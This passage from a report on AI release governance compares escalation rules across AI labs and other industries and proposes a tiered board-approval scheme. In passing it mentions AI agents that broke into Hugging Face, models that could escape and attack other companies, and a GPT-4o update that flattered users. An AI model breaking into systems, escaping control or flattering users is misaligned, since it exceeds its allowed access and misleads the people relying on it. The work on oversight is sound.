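A list of risky kinds of change would catch some releases that look harmless in tests, but a company also needs a rule for changes that aren't on the list. The table compares the rules in the earlier cases and includes two launches for which no rule required a higher-level decision.

| Case | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse | What sends a decision upward | Does spread count? |
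|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch, 2022 | Not public | OpenAI's management | The board, once it knew | Capability thresholds, which the launch probably did not reach | No |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Product staff, though some testers had doubts | Not public; most likely product leaders | OpenAI's staff, who withdrew it | Nothing that applied to this update | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Dangerous ability in biology, cybersecurity or AI research | Only in total deaths or losses |
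| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Staff experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its power over the chief executive | Heavy reliance on a marginal risk argument | Only at the catastrophic level |
| EU Code of Practice | An independent risk monitor advises | The company chooses, probably an executive | The company chooses, under board-level oversight | The company's own criteria for acceptable risk | It can |
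| Universities | Faculty | Faculty on courses, the board on new degrees | The board or president, with written reasons | The subject, especially money | No |
| Nursing councils | Ward council | Council or managers, depending on the hospital | Managers | The subject | No |
| Genetic research | The scientist | The scientist, local committee, NIH or its director | NIH, by withholding approval or money | The kind of experiment | Partly, through the rule on drug resistance |
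| Nuclear plants | Plant staff | The operator or the regulator | The regulator | Any one of eight criteria | Partly, through radiation doses |

The two AI companies escalate release decisions based on what a model can do or how executives argue for it, so a product team could still decide on a release that does a small amount of harm to each of millions of people. The nuclear rule has the most useful structure for AI releases because a change that meets any one of its eight criteria needs approval, so a good result on one criterion cannot offset a bad result on another.

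### How other companies decide

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies. Three of them divide authority differently from OpenAI and Anthropic:

- Microsoft gives designated senior executives authority over risk, and its policy is subject to internal audit.
- Meta refers decisions to a leadership team. It promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which is a form of the marginal risk argument.
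- G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board. Despite the name, this is a committee of managers: the chief responsible AI officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel.

Google DeepMind has been less clear about who decides. Version 2.0 of its policy named three internal councils, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function", according to Stelling and colleagues. Under version 3.0, the company reviews a safety case before an external release, and before a large internal rollout if the model has reached certain levels of dangerous ability (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Version 3.1, published as the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added a section on governance. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and notes that the company still relies on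 its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

Stelling and colleagues scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others checked them. The median company scored 18% overall. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

| Score (%) | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
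|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34 | 33 | 24 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Named owner for each risk | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 75 |
| Rules for development and release decisions | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Escalation after an incident | 50 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk committee of managers | 0 | 0 | 90 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 25 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A company could score 100% on both release decisions and "escalation" and still have no rule that sends a dangerous release to its board. To score well on release decisions, a company must describe clearly how it makes key decisions and on what basis, but it may let anyone make them. A company that let its product team approve everything could score well by saying so plainly. The "escalation" score concerns incidents such as security breaches, not referring difficult releases to someone more senior.

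The researchers acknowledge that they scored written promises, not whether companies keep them or carry them out well. For example, xAI had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for doing so. The scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind also apply to policy versions that the companies have since replaced. The researchers' institute, SaferAI, helped write G42's policy, and some of the researchers had co-written the framework that their criteria came from. They published their reasons for each score, but these interests are a reason to check G42's high marks with particular care.

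### Severity in the UN Guiding Principles

Companies in other industries already have a way to judge harm that takes account of spread. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, use three measures of how severe an impact is:

- *Scale*: how grave the harm is.
- *Scope*: how many people it affects.
- *Irremediability*: how far it is impossible to restore those people to a position at least as good as before.

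Scale corresponds to what AI companies call severity, and scope to what they call spread. Irremediability covers only part of reversibility, because it concerns whether the harm can be repaired, not whether the product can be withdrawn. The UN human rights office explained in a 2012 guide that an impact can be severe on one of these measures alone, and that a low probability does not offset high severity.

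The principles help a company choose which harms to deal with first, but they don't establish who inside the company should decide or set numerical cut-offs. They also concern human rights, which a 25-dollar mistake would rarely violate. An AI company that wanted to base its approval levels on them would have to add its own cut-offs and include smaller harms.

### An illustrative set of tiers

The following scheme is an original illustration. No company or regulator uses it, and a company that adopted it would need to adjust the cut-offs.

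| Test | 1. Team | 2. Safety committee | 3. Chief executive and named safety officer, with notice to the board | 4. Board approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Severity*: worst harm in a year | Annoyance or a small loss | Distress or a loss that takes months to get over | Up to 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, together or separately |
| *Spread*: people left materially worse off in a year | Under 1,000 | Up to 100,000 | Up to 10 million | Over 10 million people, or losses above 1 billion dollars in total |
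| *Reversibility* | The company can withdraw the release within a day, and the harm then ends | Withdrawal takes longer, or repairing the harm takes work | The company cannot withdraw the release, or some harm is permanent | The harm could keep growing whatever anyone did |
| *Uncertainty* | Good tests, and a good record for similar changes | A tester has an unexplained doubt, or the tests miss a likely harm | Safety staff object, or the release reaches a new kind of user or use | Nobody can put a credible limit on a harm that may be serious |

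A person is "materially worse off" if they lose at least 10 dollars a year, or something comparable in health, time or judgement. People who never use the product also count. The highest score on any test sets the tier.

At tier 3, the chief executive and the safety officer must both sign, and the directors must be told at least three working days before the release, in time to object. At tier 4, the same two people sign the proposal, but the release cannot go ahead until the board votes yes.

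Staff would need four further rules to score a release:

- *Count only harms with a cause.* Someone must be able to describe how the change could produce the harm, and the evidence must not rule it out. Without the first condition, every update to a popular product would go to the board, because no test can exclude every rare harm.
- *Assume the main safeguard fails.* A team that trusts its own safeguards would otherwise give a dangerous model a low score.
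- *Compare the change with the last version that a higher tier approved,* not with the version just before it.
- *Ignore competitors.* A rival's careless release does not lower the score.

Unlike California's law, the scheme does not require the harm to come from a single incident. A chatbot whose medical advice could kill 200 people in separate conversations would go to the board. The hypothetical assistant that costs 400 million users $25 each would also go to the board, if someone had noticed that this could happen.

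### Why the highest score sets the tier

Risk managers often multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Stelling and colleagues report, for instance, that NVIDIA's policy defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability. Multiplying these factors can be a sensible way to compare similar risks, but it is a poor way to decide who should approve a release.

Suppose a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that someone uses it to kill 200,000 people, an expected loss of two deaths a year. A second model gives bad advice about medicines and will probably also cause two deaths a year. If a company sent release decisions to its board only when the expected loss was above 50 deaths a year, the board would see neither. Yet the first model could cause one of the worst disasters in history, and nobody can measure a probability that small. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000,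 the expected loss would be 200 deaths a year.

An assessor can miss the thin harm in a different way. The imaginary assistant causes one 25-dollar mistake in every thousand conversations, an average loss of 2.5 cents per conversation. An assessor who looked at one conversation at a time would reasonably ignore it, but over the 400 billion conversations that users have each year, the loss adds up to 10 billion dollars. And if staff thought there was only a 5% chance that the assistant had this fault, the expected loss would be 500 million dollars, which is below the billion-dollar line even though users would actually lose either nothing or 10 billion dollars.

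Averaging the four scores would also hide both harms, so neither case would reach the board. A model that could help a small group kill thousands might score 4 for severity, 2 for spread, 3 for reversibility and 2 for uncertainty, which averages 2.75. The assistant might score 1, 4, 2 and 2, which averages 2.25.

Using the highest score produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly gave a 4 to 1 in 20 harmless releases, and the errors were independent, about 19% of harmless releases would go to the board. The company could reduce this by reviewing past scores each year and correcting cut-offs that had sent too many releases to the board. Probability still matters once a release reaches the board, because directors may reasonably approve one with a very remote danger and large benefits.

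### Using the plausible upper bound

Suppose staff estimate that an update will leave 50,000 people worse off, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 5,000 to 20 million. The safety committee would decide if the tier is set by the best estimate, but the board would decide if it is set by the upper bound.

The upper bound is the better guide because an unnecessary review takes some of the company's time, whereas a missed one could leave 20 million people worse off without any senior person having considered the risk. Using the upper bound also gives the team a reason to run better tests, because a larger trial showing that no more than 80,000 people could be affected would return the decision to the safety committee. If the best estimate set the tier, a team with a low estimate would gain nothing from further testing and might have to raise its estimate. Similarly, Stelling and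 colleagues recommend safety margins in capability thresholds because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

A pessimist could abuse this rule by naming an enormous number of people who might be harmed. Where data exist, the company could use the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Where they don't, the person proposing a figure should have to explain in writing how the harm would reach that many people. An exaggerated figure could still delay a release but not block it, because the higher tier could still review the argument and approve.

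A staged release lets a company keep an uncertain decision at a lower level for a while. If only 100,000 randomly chosen users get an update, it can't leave more than 100,000 users worse off, although it might affect other people through them. The safety committee could approve that trial if the other tests scored 2 or less. If the trial then showed that the average loss was no more than 2 dollars a year, the total for 400 million users would be at most 800 million dollars, and the full release would not need a board vote on that ground. If the trial showed only that the average loss was no more than 40 dollars a year, the board would decide.

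### Four OpenAI releases under the scheme

The scores below are judgements based on what OpenAI could have known before each decision, and another assessor might differ by a point.

| Release | Severity | Spread | Reversibility | Uncertainty | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3: notice to the board |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3: notice to the board |
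| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4: board approval |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4: board approval, if OpenAI had wanted to release it |

ChatGPT reaches tier 3 only because it opened an existing kind of model to a new audience. Helen Toner complained that the board did not learn of the launch in advance. Under tier 3 the directors would have learned of it, but they would not have voted on it, even though it changed the whole industry. The same test would send many unsuccessful products to the chief executive, which seems acceptable in return for advance notice.

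The GPT-4o result depends on who scores the update. If one in a thousand of the model's 500 million users acted on bad encouragement, 500,000 people could be worse off, which gives a 3 for spread. But the update would get that score only if someone first suggested that it might flatter people. The product team, looking at good test results, could have scored it 1 on everything. If the testers who found it "off" had recorded an objection, the update would have gone to tier 3 under the uncertainty test, whatever its other scores.

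Under the instruction to assume that the main safeguard fails, the decision to release GPT-6 Astra goes to the board. OpenAI believed its safeguards sufficiently reduced the danger, so a score that relied on them might have left the directors with no say over a model that could break into a hardened operating system.

The result is less satisfying for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the board would have had to approve its release but OpenAI's staff could withhold it without asking anyone. That is sensible when the reason is a safety failure, but it would also let managers cancel a beneficial model for commercial reasons without the directors' knowledge. The board could ask for a monthly list of cancelled releases.

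The scheme also handles safety improvements badly. An update meant to improve how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users could plausibly cause deaths if it went wrong, so it would score 3 or 4 for severity. But waiting for approval might also lead to deaths. One solution is to let the chief executive and the safety officer release an urgent repair immediately and have the board review it within a week. The safety officer would have to confirm that the update was a repair, because product teams would otherwise have a reason to call every update a repair.

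The board's workload would be manageable. It would probably have voted on two or three of the ten releases and changes in OpenAI's changelog for September and October 2026: GPT-6 Astra and one or both of the models for biological research. The team would still have decided on the fix for an image fault.

### Who scores a release

A product team that wants to launch has a reason to score its own release too low. It may also do so by mistake, as at San Onofre, where engineers did not recognise a design error and so could not report its effects. The team should therefore propose the scores, and someone with nothing to gain from the launch should be able to change them. Any member of the safety committee could raise a score alone, but only the whole committee could lower one.

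Some changes should go to the committee however the team scores them. These could include releasing a new model, publishing weights, giving a new group of users access, and training on users' approval. An auditor could check a random sample of the changes that teams decided themselves.

A team could also divide a large change into small ones. Suppose ten updates each leave another 90,000 people worse off. If staff score each update separately, each needs only the safety committee's approval. If they instead compare each update with the last version that a higher tier approved, the second update brings the total to 180,000 and goes to the chief executive. This works only if staff keep the old version and can test it against the new one.

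### What directors need before they vote

Directors who approve a release without understanding it add little protection. They should judge how much danger the public should bear in return for the benefits, but they don't need to repeat the hacking tests. The safety committee should send its findings straight to them, along with the strongest objection to the release in its author's own words. They should also have an adviser who does not report to the chief executive. Most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues examined do not describe any role for the board, so many companies would have to create most of this process.

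Even well-informed directors may get used to saying yes. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Catholic Church, which for about four centuries appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The Church stripped the office of its power in 1983, and John Paul II canonised more saints than all the popes of the previous five centuries combined. The change may not have caused the increase, since a pope who wanted more saints might have weakened the office for that reason. A board could easily copy the practice by asking one director to argue against each tier 4 release. It could also record how many proposals changed after a challenge, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more informative than the number of releases stopped.

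Delay is a stronger objection, because a company whose rivals are a few months behind can't wait for a quarterly meeting. But a board committee could promise to vote within five working days of receiving a complete proposal. If it missed the deadline, the release would still wait, and the committee would have to explain the delay to the full board. Treating silence as consent would be faster, but releases could then go ahead without the committee's approval, which would put it back in an oversight role.

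Directors' financial interests are harder to deal with. A director who owns shares may gain from a launch as much as the chief executive does, so the company could reserve tier 4 votes for directors who own no shares in it and do no business with it. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust are partial examples. However, few directors may qualify, and those who do may know less about the company. They may also want to keep their seats, so somebody other than the chief executive should decide whether to reappoint them.

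### Three proposals for dividing authority

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to state publicly who can block a release and who is accountable for approving it. They would accept an answer only if it names a person, gives the date the arrangement began, and includes a number that outsiders can check. It must also show that someone has used or tested the power to stop a release, or honestly state that nobody has yet. Before acting on each decision, the company would record the evidence, who challenged the decision, and whether anyone could still undo it. It would publish a summary but keep the challengers' names confidential.

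The requirement for a test is the most useful part of this proposal, because a formal power may not work in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Switzerland's financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI company could test its own arrangement by having a junior tester halt a minor release without warning, then measuring how long the halt took and checking whether a manager tried to get around it. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a professional interest in the idea. The authors also acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not establish that their measures would work.

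In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, recommends two bodies to oversee a company's most advanced internal systems before release. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test each system, apply restrictions and write a report. An independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then make the final decision on whether staff may use the system, and specify who may use it and for what purpose. Its members could be outside experts or, for systems that affect national security, government officials.

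To enforce its decisions, the overseeing board could also review staff use of the system daily, audit staff permissions and rely on automatic lockouts when someone breaks the rules. Daily reviews would be too much work for part-time members, so they would need their own staff. Stix and colleagues also warn that others may have the authority to disband or overrule an external board, and they cite what happened to OpenAI's earlier board. A company could reduce that danger by requiring an outside body's consent to abolish the board.

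The tiers also work for internal use with little change. A system that only 500 employees can use might seem to score 1 for spread, but it would score 3 or 4 for severity if it could escape and attack other companies. Because the highest score sets the tier, the decision would go to more senior people before anyone proposed a release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face at that stage.

The remaining proposal, from the 2025 risk management framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee and audit how the company manages it. The framework also supplied the criteria for the study of twelve companies. In that study's interpretation, an executive owns each risk, a risk officer who doesn't own the risk makes sure the process works, a board committee oversees them, and internal auditors check the controls independently.

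Stelling and colleagues could not tell which of these roles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has. The officer approves releases, which is a decision-making role, but also supervises the policy, which is a checking role. The safety officer at tier 3 would also have a conflict, since someone who signs a release cannot judge it independently. The company would need an auditor who reports to the board and has never signed a release.

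### Why stopping can sit low and approving high

A company can safely let many people stop a release and only a few approve one, because wrongly approving a release can cost far more than wrongly stopping it. Suppose a week's delay costs 50 million dollars and would let staff find and remove a fault that would otherwise cost users 10 billion. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of the fault is more than about 0.5%. A single tester could have good reason to think the chance is that high. Whoever approves the release should be at least 99.5% confident that the fault is absent, and one tester can rarely justify that much confidence.

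Testers also see problems first. If a tester had to persuade the chief executive before holding a release, the warning would pass through several people who wanted the launch to go ahead. Managers should not be able to punish someone who holds a release in good faith and turns out to be wrong, or staff will hold releases only when they are certain of a problem.

The power needs limits, since any employee could otherwise hold up a rival team's work indefinitely. A stop could expire after 72 hours unless the safety committee extended it, and whoever ordered it would have to give a written reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest similar limits for an outside supervisor, with a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend and a fast right of appeal.

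Stopping a release can also do harm. Holding back a new model leaves users where they were, but suddenly withdrawing one they rely on may hurt them, as OpenAI found when some users objected to losing GPT-4o. Blocking a security repair could be worse than releasing it with a small fault. Staff should therefore have the widest power to stop releases that have not yet happened. For an established product, they could restrict the dangerous function at once and leave full withdrawal to the safety committee or the chief executive, unless people were in immediate danger.

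Restoring an older version needs care too. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it restored a version that was also too flattering, according to the New York Times investigation. Staff should be able to restore an older version immediately, but the safety committee should check it within days, because users will be exposed to any faults it has.

Restarting a stopped release or training run needs the same approval as starting it. If a tester stops a tier 4 release and the product team can resume it without the board's approval, the board no longer controls it. Whoever asks to restart should explain what caused the stop and what has changed since, and the person who raised the concern should be able to reply before the vote.
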